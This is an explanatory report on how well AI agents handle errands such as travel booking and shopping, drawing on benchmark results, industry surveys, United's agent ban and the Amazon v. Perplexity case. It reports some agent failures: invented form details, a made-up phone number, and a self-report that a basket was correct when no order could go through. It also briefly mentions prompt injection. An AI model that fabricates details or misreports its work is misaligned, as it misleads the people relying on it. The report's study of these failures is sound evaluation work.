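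| Mistake | What raises the alarm | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| A code change breaks a function | A test fails | Restoring the earlier version |
| The agent misspells "Lisbon" in a flight search | The site finds no flights | Typing it again |
| The agent picks 12 May instead of 12 April | Nothing | Nothing before payment, perhaps the whole fare afterwards |
| The agent mistypes the child's birth date | Nothing, until someone compares it with the passport | Nothing before payment, perhaps a fee or a new ticket afterwards |
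| The agent books a non-refundable room for the wrong night | Nothing, until someone reads the confirmation | The price of the room |

If an agent enters the wrong date, the booking site accepts it because it is still a valid date, then calculates a price and repeats the date in the confirmation email. Every later step uses the same wrong date. The agent books a hotel for that week, so a check that the flights match the hotel finds no problem. Only a comparison with the family's calendar or the original request would reveal the mistake.

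Errors are easier to catch and undo in programming than in travel booking, but the difference is one of degree. A program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing, and an agent that deletes a database with no backup cannot restore it. Travelers can undo some booking mistakes if they buy a refundable fare.

Several experiments fit this account. When researchers at Princeton made tools crash at random, an error that is easy to notice, most agents coped well. But an agent can notice a problem and still repair it badly, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did when outside events disrupted its Trip+ itineraries. On TravelPlanner, external checks raised one model's pass rate from 4.4% to 20.6%. This comes closest to isolating the effect of error detection, although the model also received information about what was wrong.

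Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that had already failed. Agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to, and both conditions are common in errands.

### What failed bookings look like

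ClawBench records every click and message, so it shows what agents do after something goes wrong. Failed runs were often longer than successful ones. Zhang and colleagues counted a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 64 in its successes, and the longest failure used 354. For Gemini 3 Flash, the medians were 74 and 45. In these longer runs, the agents kept going rather than giving up too soon, and many were retrying something that had already failed, such as a bot check or a final submission.

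Some difference in length is inevitable, because a successful run stops when the job is done, while a failing one can go on until the time limit. The medians also leave out runs that never properly started. Across all 153 of Sonnet's runs, the median was 61 calls, and failed runs typically ended sooner than successful ones, after 540 seconds compared with 698, so there must have been many short failures as well as the long ones.

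Three models responded differently to trouble when asked to create a poll with four possible meeting times on the scheduling site Doodle. Qwen 3.5 began by clicking through the calendar a week at a time, switched to the month view because this would have taken too long, and finished in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 couldn't select times in the weekly grid, tried about a dozen workarounds in JavaScript and then stopped, offering to use a different site. Gemini 3 Flash sent a badly formed command and received an error message. It then sent nearly the same command more than a hundred times, each time adding the word "Inner" to the name of the button, until time ran out.

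All three agents planned the task correctly at the start. Gemini even received an error message that listed what was wrong with the command, but it never changed the part the message identified.

Zhang and colleagues also read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes with more than one label.

| What went wrong | Runs | Could the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bot check stopped the agent | 8 | Yes |
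| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 | Yes, the form was still open |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Yes |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 | No warning |
| The agent looped on a page that kept changing | 3 | Yes |
| The agent invented details for a form | 2 | No warning |

The last column is an interpretation, but it complicates the contrast with software. In 23 of the 29 labels the problem was in plain view, so this model's difficulty on these sites was mostly in repairing errors rather than noticing them. Some of these problems, such as bot checks, may have had no legitimate fix. One of the wrong-product labels is doubtful because the agent added a 20-piece box of McNuggets, as the task asked, but the human had apparently ordered two boxes of ten.

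Silent errors may matter more as agents get past the visible obstacles. When Owl Alpha reached the right final request on ClawBench's second set of tasks, it usually submitted faulty details. Sonnet also entered a made-up phone number on a charity's website, and the judge still passed the run.

An agent's own report cannot replace a separate warning that something has gone wrong. In the McNuggets run, Sonnet reviewed the basket, reported that both items were correct and went to checkout. It finally sent a request without the basket's identification number, so no order could have gone through.

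### When stopping is caution and when it is failure

Six of the eight models had many failures in which they reached the last confirmation page but never pressed the button. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation at the last mile, a label that fits some cases better than others. In their main example, Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in a basket on the beauty site Soko Glam, opened the checkout and filled in a name and email address. The record ends while it is typing the street. This looks like an interrupted run, because an agent wary of spending money would more likely stop at the payment button than halfway through an address.

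The benchmark counts any stop before the final action as a failure unless the task's rules allow it. This is reasonable for most of these tasks, because the instruction explicitly told the agent to complete the purchase, and an agent that fills the basket and stops has not done that.

Stopping at the same point would be good judgement if something had changed since the instruction. If the Lisbon fare rises from £600 to £900 at checkout, the agent no longer has clear permission to pay, so it should ask. If it keeps the basket full, holds the fare and sends a message such as "the price has gone up, shall I still book?", the parents can get the ticket with one tap instead of starting again, as they would have to if it abandoned the tab.

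Suppose an agent is about to book flights that cost £900 without a refund, asking a parent first takes up £1 worth of their time, and the parent would spot any mistake. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by £900 exceeds £1, so the agent should ask unless it is about 99.9% sure the booking is right. For a £5 purchase that the family can return for free, it should nearly always go ahead without asking.

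That comparison requires an agent to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker was barely better than chance at telling its good runs from its bad ones. A fixed rule to pause before every irreversible step, however confident the agent is, avoids this problem. Perplexity's browser agent paused in this way before it paid for the reporter's Southwest ticket. For the Lisbon trip, the agent would ask the parents three questions, about the flights, the hotel and the aquarium, each while they could still correct a wrong date for free.

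## Preferences the user does not state

Pausing before each payment can help the parents catch a wrong date, but it works less well for preferences they didn't state. A flight that lands in Lisbon at midnight can match the dates, fit the budget and meet every requirement in the request. The parents still may not want to carry a sleeping five-year-old through passport control. If they notice the landing time only at checkout, the agent has to search again and perhaps change the hotel too.

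A wish like this is an unstated preference, the kind of requirement that GPT-5.6 missed most often on TREK. But "unstated" covers several situations, and an agent can't handle them all the same way.

### Four kinds of unstated preference

| Kind | Example from the Lisbon trip | How an agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Known but not mentioned | The child gets carsick on coaches | Look through past messages, or ask before planning |
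| Implied by circumstances | A five-year-old shouldn't have dinner at ten | Infer it from the request |
| Dependent on the options found | How large a saving would justify landing at midnight | Search first, then ask with both prices in view |
| Not yet formed | Whether to stay in the hilly old town or near a beach | Show contrasting options and see how the parents react |

The midnight flight belongs in two rows. An agent can infer from the child's age that the parents would rather land earlier, but not how much they would pay to do so. Asking them before it searches won't settle this, because their answer depends on how much they would save. They might accept a midnight landing to save £200 but not to save £20.

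Preferences that the user has not yet formed are the hardest to handle, because there is nothing for the user to report or the agent to infer. Parents who have never been to Lisbon may have no view on the old town until they see photographs of the hills and think about the pushchair. If an agent presses them for an answer too early, they may give one and then abandon it when they see the options. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *UserBench* that people often make a request before they have fully worked out their goals.

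### When a question is worth asking

An agent that doesn't know a user's preference can ask or guess. It can also take an easily reversed step, such as holding a fare, and tell the user what it has done. Asking is worth the interruption when the answer could change what the agent does and a mistake would be serious.

Suppose the midnight flight is £60 cheaper than a daytime one for the whole family. The agent thinks the parents would pay either £20 or £150 to avoid the late landing, and that the two are equally likely. On average, avoiding it is worth £85 to them, which is more than £60, so an agent that has to guess should book the daytime flight. If it asks, half the time it will learn that the parents care only £20 worth. It can then switch to the cheaper flight, which leaves them £40 better off:

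value of asking = ½ × (£60 − £20) + ½ × £0 = £20

If a question takes up £1 worth of a parent's time, the agent should ask.

If the saving is £200 instead, the midnight flight is better whatever the parents answer, so there is no need to ask. There is also no need if the saving is only £10, because the daytime flight is better either way. The parents' preference is equally uncertain in all three cases, but it affects the choice only in the first. The agent has to search for flights to find out which case applies.

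If the family can cancel both flights for free, the agent can skip the question, book its best guess and tell the parents. But many people would rather be asked before any payment, even when they can cancel for free. In a Visa survey covered in Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents*, six in ten US consumers said they would not let AI spend any amount without approval.

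Seven of the twenty steps in the Lisbon trip depend on preference, and an agent that stopped to ask about each one would also leave the parents with much of the work, although some people enjoy choosing for themselves. The agent could settle most of the seven at once by sending two or three complete itineraries in a single message.

All of this assumes that the agent has noticed there is something to ask about.

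### Drawing preferences out

UserBench, from July 2025, is an early test of how well agents uncover unstated preferences, and it uses travel tasks. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o play a traveller with a vague request and hidden preferences about flights, hotels, car hire and restaurants. The traveller revealed a preference when the agent asked about the right subject, or after several turns without progress, but always indirectly. Someone who wanted a direct flight might begin, "I always keep my schedule packed tight".

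The eleven models in the test uncovered few of the preferences that users had not stated. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, uncovering 26% through its questions. When the models had to name one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o had the highest rate of suitable choices, at 36%.

GPT-4o did far better when it could offer several options. At least one suited the traveller 73% of the time, even though the model had uncovered fewer preferences than before. Part of this gain is automatic, because a longer list is more likely to contain something suitable and the scoring counted only the best item. But a real traveller benefits from a shortlist in much the same way, if they can recognise the right hotel.

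### Visa's shopping test

These models are now old, but on 5 November Visa (2026) published a test of 22 current ones from 12 labs. The agents shopped for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) explains that the buyer was also an AI agent. This buyer had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. In one scenario, it mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with a supplier. The shopping agent has to find out the budget, the video format of the family's recordings and which gaming features the television needs.

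To pass, an agent had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which meant buying nothing if no suitable product was on sale. An agent that bought the right television without asking about the recordings would fail. Visa chose this rule to exclude lucky guesses, and it makes the test stricter than a customer would be.

Each model attempted 15 scenarios three times, for 45 runs per model and 990 in total. Roberts mentions only 15 shopping trips per agent, but the scores fit 45. The best score, 82.2%, equals 37 successes out of 45 and doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 15.

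Across all models, 57.2% of runs passed, and the weakest model passed 28.9%. A Gemini model and a Muse model tied for first. A Claude model came third with 76%, three runs behind, and the best OpenAI model came sixth with 64%. Each model had only 45 runs, so the order at the top could easily change in a repeat. Meta's Muse still did surprisingly well, given that Muse models trailed GPT-6 Astra by 15 points or more on ShellBench. Finding out what a buyer wants may be a different skill from finishing an office chore, although the two tests may not have used the same model versions.

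Models passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. When a model passed a given attempt, it also passed both of the others about 60% of the time.

The agent made a purchase in 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs. The second figure overstates how often a customer would have received the wrong product, because it includes agents that bought something before uncovering every need, and some of those purchases may have been suitable by luck. In the other failed runs the agent bought nothing, which would have wasted the customer's time but not their money.

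Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Some link between uncovering needs and passing was inevitable, because a run could pass only if the model uncovered every need. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that asking good questions leads to good purchases.

Visa earns money when people pay by card and sells products for purchases by AI agents. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that the company wants mass adoption of such purchases, of which there are still few. A result like this suits that aim because it shows a problem that needs attention and leading models that can nearly solve it. A week after the announcement, a Taiwanese report of the launch, *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), gave a slightly lower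 overall pass rate of 56.6%, with the same best and worst scores, and didn't explain the difference. About six runs changing from pass to fail would account for it, so it hardly affects the result.

### Hints, profiles and answers

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) separates needs that the buyer hinted at from needs that only a question would reveal, which Visa's scores don't do. The researchers work for Shopee, an online marketplace, and built 662 shopping tasks from real Amazon products and reviews. Each task has about ten requirements. Some are in the request, some are in a customer profile that the agent can open, and the rest come out only if the agent asks. The table shows how often four of the seven models met the requirements from each source.

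| Model | In the request | In the profile | Revealed by a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% |

Almost every model opened the profile, so the lower scores in that column come mostly from agents that had the information but didn't act on it.

The seven models also struggled with requirements that a request only implied. On average, they chose correctly 51.8% of the time when a request implied at most one requirement and 27.2% of the time when it implied three or more. Adding requirements that the customer stated outright had no such effect, so the difficulty lay in inferring requirements rather than in their total number.

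Asking early didn't help much. GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, nearly always at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 asked in at most a fifth of its tasks, usually after the halfway point, yet it met almost as many of the requirements that only a question could reveal. One likely reason is that each task has a single target product, so an agent that identifies it from other clues will satisfy the hidden requirements without learning of them. Many of the early questions may also have been poor, because an agent that hasn't yet searched doesn't know which differences between products matter.

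### Working for the same person for longer

*π-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark from May by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, gives agents more than one conversation to learn a user's preferences. Each of its five simulated users, who include a pharmacist and a law trainee, gives the agent 20 tasks in succession. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden needs, such as a way of naming files that the user settled on in an earlier session.

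Each hidden need can come to light in one of three ways. The agent may meet it unprompted, the agent may ask about it, or the user may have to bring it up. The proactivity score is the share of needs that the agent met or asked about:

proactivity = (needs met unprompted + needs asked about) / all hidden needs

A session continues until every user need has been revealed. A separate completeness score then measures how much of a detailed checklist the agent's work satisfies.

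Among nine models, proactivity ranged from 43.1% for Kimi K2.5 to 67.0% for GPT-5.4, and completeness from 52.1% for Seed2.0 Pro to 67.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's completeness was 61.6%, not far below the best, so it could do the work once it had the facts, but it left the user to supply most of them. The gap was widest in legal handovers, where the models satisfied 84.1% of the checklist on average but anticipated only 38.1% of the hidden needs, often failing to mention that the file was missing something the next lawyer would need.

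Unstated preferences probably don't fully explain why agents fail. By the end of a session the agent knows everything the user wanted, but the completeness scores show that even the best model missed about a third of the checklist. Much of the work tested is professional, however, and the results may differ for errands.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from May, tests agents on tasks closer to errands, covering deliveries, restaurants and shops, and travel bookings. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company. They wrote more than 2,000 preferences for 56 simulated users. For example, one user avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition. The agent has to work out these preferences from old conversations, orders and searches, many of them irrelevant, and some preferences change between one task and the next.

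Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results. With the user's whole history in its prompt, it completed 50.3% of its runs and solved 33.7% of the tasks on all four attempts.

Some tasks also depended on a fact missing from both the history and the request, so the agent had to notice the gap and then ask the user or look the fact up. Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on those where the history was enough. Scores for DeepSeek and GLM models fell by similar amounts. Working out when to ask, as with the midnight flight, therefore seems to be a weakness separate from any difficulty in remembering what a user likes.

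Chen and colleagues then gave the agents each user's true preferences, but the agents still failed nearly half the time. The Claude models succeeded 51.2% of the time and the DeepSeek models 52.7%. In the ordinary runs, without this information, the agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user. Ratings are a reasonable guide when nothing is known about the user, but a highly rated restaurant may serve little that a user with dietary restrictions can eat.

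### What clearer instructions change

In their study of repeated runs on OSWorld's desktop tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the effect of unstated preferences another way, by stating them. They rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, while trying not to give away how to do the task. In other trials they kept the original wording and let the agent try again up to five times after a failure. Some agents were told only that they had failed, while others received feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table shows the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

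| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, no explanation | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions closed just over a fifth of the gap between GPT-5's score and 100%. GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with clear instructions and one attempt than with several attempts and no explanation, which fits the earlier finding that repeating a misunderstood task tends to repeat the failure. Kimi gained little from clearer wording but a great deal from feedback, so it may have needed information about what was wrong with its own attempt.

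The agents could retry in both of the last two columns, so the difference between the columns is the effect of the explanation. It added 7.5 points for GPT-5, 3.8 for Claude and 13.8 for Kimi.

A family booking a holiday couldn't reproduce these conditions, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the scripts that grade the tasks, and the simulated user had access to evaluation results. Some of the clarifications may also have described quirks of the grader that no user would care about, in which case part of the gain reflects strict grading rather than unstated preferences. Even with these advantages, GPT-5 failed at least one run in three on 37% of the tasks.

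### Simulated users and human strangers

All of these tests rely on artificial users, which *π-BENCH* and VitaBench 2.0 both list as a limitation. The most important difference from real people may be that an artificial user's preferences are set in advance. Visa's buyer may not mention that the television needs Dolby Vision, a picture format, but the requirement is on its list from the start. UserBench is meant to represent people who haven't settled their goals, but its travellers also have fixed preferences, which they reveal slowly. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these tests about preferences that a person forms while looking at the options.

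Artificial users could also make agents look better or worse in other ways. They reply at once and don't lose patience with repeated questions, which favours agents that ask a lot. But they may also be less direct than real people. A real traveller would probably just say "direct flights, please", while UserBench's traveller talks about a packed schedule. Du and colleagues avoided the variability of a simulated conversation by using scripted answers triggered by keywords. In a check of 651 well-aimed questions, the script failed to recognise 24.

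A human assistant who had never met the family wouldn't know about the carsickness either. Visa invites the public to try its test but gave no human score with its results, so the agents' 57% could be better or worse than a shop assistant's score.

This objection is an excuse for not knowing a preference, but not for failing to ask about it. A travel agent who booked a family holiday without asking about the child would seem careless. The objection is strongest for TREK, where the agents weren't allowed to ask anything, and much weaker for EComAgentBench and VitaBench 2.0, where the agents often had the relevant information and didn't use it.

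### Memory and its cost in privacy

An assistant that remembers past trips would need to ask less. *π-BENCH* tested the value of memory by deleting the earlier sessions from groups of related tasks and running only the last one. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell from 78.5% to 64.9%, and the average drop across three models was 9.5 points. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points because the simulated user supplied whatever the agent had missed, so memory mostly saved the user from repeating things.

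Long user histories are harder for agents to use well. On VitaBench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 50.3% of tasks with the full record in its prompt, 45.4% when it relied on notes that it kept and updated itself, and 43.0% when software retrieved old records by their similarity to the request. Of 27 models, counting those tested with and without reasoning separately, 14 did better with their own notes than with the full record, but the six strongest did best with the full record. Accuracy also tended to decline over a user's successive tasks, as the history grew and early mistakes in the notes carried forward.

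Memory helps most with preferences that the user knows but doesn't mention. It can suggest how a family has chosen between saving money and getting more sleep on past trips, but not whether they will make the same choice now that their child is older and starts school on Monday. An agent that has learned to book a cot will eventually book one after the child has outgrown it.

The details that make an agent's memory useful are often private, such as a child's travel sickness, a parent's stomach condition or the weeks when the house will be empty. If the agent stores them, it may pass them on to a hotel or airline that doesn't need them. ShellBench's clinic task was designed to catch this kind of lapse. In another survey by Visa, roughly 85% of American respondents said it was important to be able to see what data a service collects and to customise or delete their shopping information. A short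 list that the parents can read and edit would meet much of that demand, and would let them delete entries such as the cot.

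## Blocked websites, liability and the cost of checking

An agent that knows all the family's preferences may still fail to buy their tickets because the airline forbids agents. A better model won't change that, though it may fix other failures, such as being unable to operate the calendar on a booking page.

### Ability and permission

An agent needs the parents to authorise the purchase and the seller to accept software as their representative. It may lack either permission even if it is fully able to book the flight.

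Bain's booking attempts ran into both limits in the agents' ability and barriers set by websites. Browser agents got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors, sometimes looping for 10 to 20 minutes before giving up. Most customers can use these controls, so the agents lacked ability. CAPTCHAs, two-factor authentication and identity checks also interrupted bookings. Sites use these to keep software out or to confirm that the right person is present. Session time-outs are harder to classify because they apply to everyone but mostly affect slow visitors. Bain's description is better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they occur.

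Bot detection is usually the earliest barrier. A website uses a visitor's behaviour and browser to estimate whether the visitor is a person or a program. It may then refuse the visit or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Sites have good reasons for this, such as preventing fake orders and stopping competitors from copying prices in bulk. But an agent looking for three seats to Lisbon may resemble the programs the site wants to exclude. Bot checks stopped 8 of the 26 failed ClawBench runs that Zhang and colleagues labelled.

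A login connects the visit to an account, which may hold addresses, saved cards and loyalty points. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on the customer's phone. Some sellers also ask for an identity document, and a bank may ask the cardholder to approve a payment in its app. At each of these points, a well-behaved agent should stop and hand over to the parents. A test with nobody available to take over will record a failure, even though a parent at home could approve the payment in a few seconds.

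### United's ban on booking agents

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines changed its contract of carriage, the terms that apply to every ticket it sells. The airline now bans unauthorised third-party AI agents from booking, changing or servicing tickets and may cancel any reservation that breaks the rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026).

United gave security as one reason. An agent needs a customer's personal information, including payment credentials, to make a booking (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, 2026). The airline also believes that agents may break Department of Transportation and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules (Campbell, *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, 2026). For example, passengers have to make certain affirmations at check-in, which United says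 they cannot legally delegate to an automated system.

There is also a commercial reason. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said openly that the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Aviation Week describes the same worry across the industry. If agents control shopping and booking, airlines may lose influence over prices, paid extras and loyalty schemes.

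The check-in rule is a good reason to leave check-in to the passenger, but it doesn't explain a ban on booking a seat three months earlier. The security argument covers booking too, though it would also support requiring agents to meet a standard. The commercial argument best fits the breadth of the ban, and the word "unauthorised" leaves United free to admit agents on its own terms. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the wording could also catch award search tools, which help people find seats they can book with frequent-flyer miles.

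Because of the right to cancel, an agent could choose the right flight, enter every name correctly and receive a confirmation, and the family could still lose the booking. No benchmark described so far would detect this kind of failure.

### Amazon against Perplexity

United acted through its contract with passengers. Amazon first tried to keep agents out by using anti-hacking laws in a dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser. Comet's optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon using the customer's own account.

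In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to be open about what its agent was doing in Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the agent off Amazon's site while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

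The deciding question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. Comet runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Judge Smith, writing for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), therefore concluded that the customer accesses Amazon and that the Assistant is a tool.

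Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. It relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to operate on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court in that case had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. He added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity, and that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability.

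Amazon also submitted statements that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and argued that this would damage its relationship with customers. The panel found the evidence of this harm weak, partly because customers had chosen to use the Assistant and might not blame Amazon for the Assistant's mistakes.

The court's opinion on Perplexity's shopping agent concerns only an agent that runs on the customer's own machine, and it rests on the evidence then before the court. An agent that opened Amazon's pages from its developer's servers would raise a different question. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reads the outcome more broadly, as leaving retailers with no statute that lets them bar agents. Smith also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

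On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, the latest reported step in the case (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling settled only the temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case.

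Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse the evening before. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

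Given that wording, the August ruling may create a problem for customers. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, the developer has a defence against a charge of hacking. But the customer also accepted the site's terms and may be the one who broke them.

### How far rules explain the failures

Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin argued in January 2026 that infrastructure and law hold agents back more than ability does. According to PPC Land, they started with the design of booking sites, where prices may appear only after a click, seats disappear as other people buy them, and parts of a page respond to a hovering cursor. When they watched ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, try to book a flight, it made errors and took much longer than a person would.

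They argued that nobody knew whether an agent inherits its user's right to visit a site. Many terms of service forbid robots, and companies could cite the Power Ventures case against an agent that kept returning after a refusal. Sellers also have a motive to refuse agents, because many earn money from advertising and an agent can compare thousands of offers without being drawn to the sponsored ones. Imas and Fradkin expected platforms to favour "bowling-shoe agents", which customers have to borrow from the platform, over agents that customers bring themselves.

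They proposed a right to use an agent on any site the user may visit themselves. The agent would have to use the user's credentials, act only on the user's instructions, identify itself as an AI agent and collect no more data than the transaction needs. They accepted that agents bring new risks, such as prompt injection, in which hidden text on a page causes the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. To address these risks, they proposed letting sites set security standards but not ban agents altogether.

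Much of what has happened since fits this argument. United's ban and Amazon's block on Muse both stop agents regardless of how well they work, and Amazon has launched agents of its own. The August ruling weakened one part of the legal case, because the court declined to treat Comet like Power Ventures, but terms of service now serve much of the same purpose.

The comparison with ability is less convincing. No seller can turn an agent away on ShellBench or TREK, yet the best model on ShellBench still failed more than a third of its runs, and the best on TREK failed more than half of the solvable trips. Even the Atlas example is ambiguous. The page was badly suited to an agent, but people get through such pages every day. A more capable agent might too, just as agents have learned to handle short desktop tasks.

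An agent's success rate is the share of errands on which sellers let it in, multiplied by the share of those it completes correctly. If, to use invented figures, sellers let an agent in 70% of the time and it does the job correctly on 60% of those occasions, it completes 42% of its errands. Removing every barrier would raise this to 60%, and perfecting the agent would raise it to 70%. Imas and Fradkin's claim is strongest for particular sellers, such as United, where the chance of permission may be close to zero. For errands in general, agents would still fail often even if every seller let them in.

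### Connections built for agents

A seller that wants agents as customers can give them a direct connection. The agent sends a structured request, with fields for the dates, the route and the number of passengers, and receives a structured list of offers. It doesn't have to operate a date picker, and it meets no CAPTCHA because the seller has agreed to take requests from software. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which PPC Land mentions, is an open standard for such exchanges between agents and retailers.

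Airlines already have similar connections to travel agencies. Travelport, which distributes airlines' offers to travel sellers, completed a live flight purchase by an AI agent over existing distribution and payment systems, according to PhocusWire's *United Airlines News*. The report appeared on 12 November, the day after United announced its ban, and describes Travelport as promoting airlines' control over the process. A single demonstration proves that such a purchase is possible, but is little evidence of how often one would succeed.

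Structured data already seems to influence which websites agents use. In a separate test of flight searches, Bain gave three language models 60 requests that named no airline. The models consulted airlines' own websites only about 5% of the time. They often sent the user to an online travel agency even when an airline was their first choice, which Bain attributes to the agencies' cleaner data. Bain's booking attempts also succeeded more often with the agencies.

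Under a typical payment standard for agents, the buyer approves a limited permission, such as paying one airline up to £600 before Friday, and the agent passes on that permission instead of the card number. If the fare rises to £900, the payment fails and the buyer can reconsider. The approval also leaves a record of what the buyer agreed to, which could help in a dispute.

An agent can still book the wrong week for £580, which is within the payment limit. Of the twenty steps listed for the Lisbon trip, direct connections mostly help with searching and purchasing. Choosing between a midnight landing and a more expensive daytime flight remains as hard as before. An agent that can buy only from connected sellers may also miss a better offer elsewhere.

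### Who pays for a wrong purchase

If the agent books the wrong week on a non-refundable fare, the loss falls on the parents at first, and they would have to recover it from the agent's developer. This is because the airline sold the seat that the agent ordered, and the bank processed a payment by an agent that the parents had authorised to buy flights.

It is uncertain whether they could. That would depend partly on the terms they accepted when they signed up, and partly on law that courts have hardly begun to apply to agents. Smith explicitly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers negligence.

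The table shows who would probably bear the cost first, inferred from general principles. The rules vary by country, and a contract can change the answer.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss first | What a dispute would turn on |
|---|---|---|
| The parents asked for the wrong month | The parents | The wording of the request |
| The agent misread a correct request | The parents | The developer's terms, and whether it was negligent |
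| The seller described the room wrongly | The parents, until the seller refunds them | A copy of the offer |
| A fraudulent page tricked the agent into paying | The parents or their bank | Whether the payment counts as authorised |
| The airline cancelled because an agent had booked | The parents, until any refund | The contract of carriage |

A developer could take on some of this risk by reimbursing users for its agent's mistakes. If one booking in twenty goes wrong and each mistake costs $300, this guarantee would cost an average of $15 per booking, plus the cost of dealing with false claims. Developers could offer it much more easily for groceries than for flights.

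### How few people buy through agents

Few purchases have tested these rules so far. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from Uber's call with analysts that agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. The company's total was 320 million rides and deliveries, so agents booked fewer than two in a million. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said agents had placed perhaps several hundred orders since they began operating. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the number from agents "very non-material".

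These figures come from soon after Muse and OpenAI's Dots launched in September. The companies can also count only the agents they recognise, so the total would miss an agent that looks like an ordinary browser. But the undercount would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Muse already had millions of users, who used it mostly for shopping, so many of them presumably asked it for suggestions and then bought the product themselves.

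Unreliable agents are one possible reason, but the people Osmonbekov quotes offer others. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, pointed out that customers take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. Even an agent that never makes a mistake can't save much of that time. Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, similarly argued that AI companies are complicating tasks that were already simple.

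Chesky's explanation for Airbnb is nearly the opposite. Planning a trip takes a long time, but 80% of travellers say they like the research. They want to look at photographs, compare homes and decide with their companions. This would explain why a family wants to choose its own hotel, but not why it would also want to type passport names into a form.

Michael Klein of Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, emphasised trust, saying shoppers won't hand over a card number until they know where and why an agent will use it. This fits Visa's finding that six in ten US consumers would not let AI spend anything without approval. Distrust is hard to separate from unreliability, because it makes sense to be cautious with an agent that often makes mistakes.

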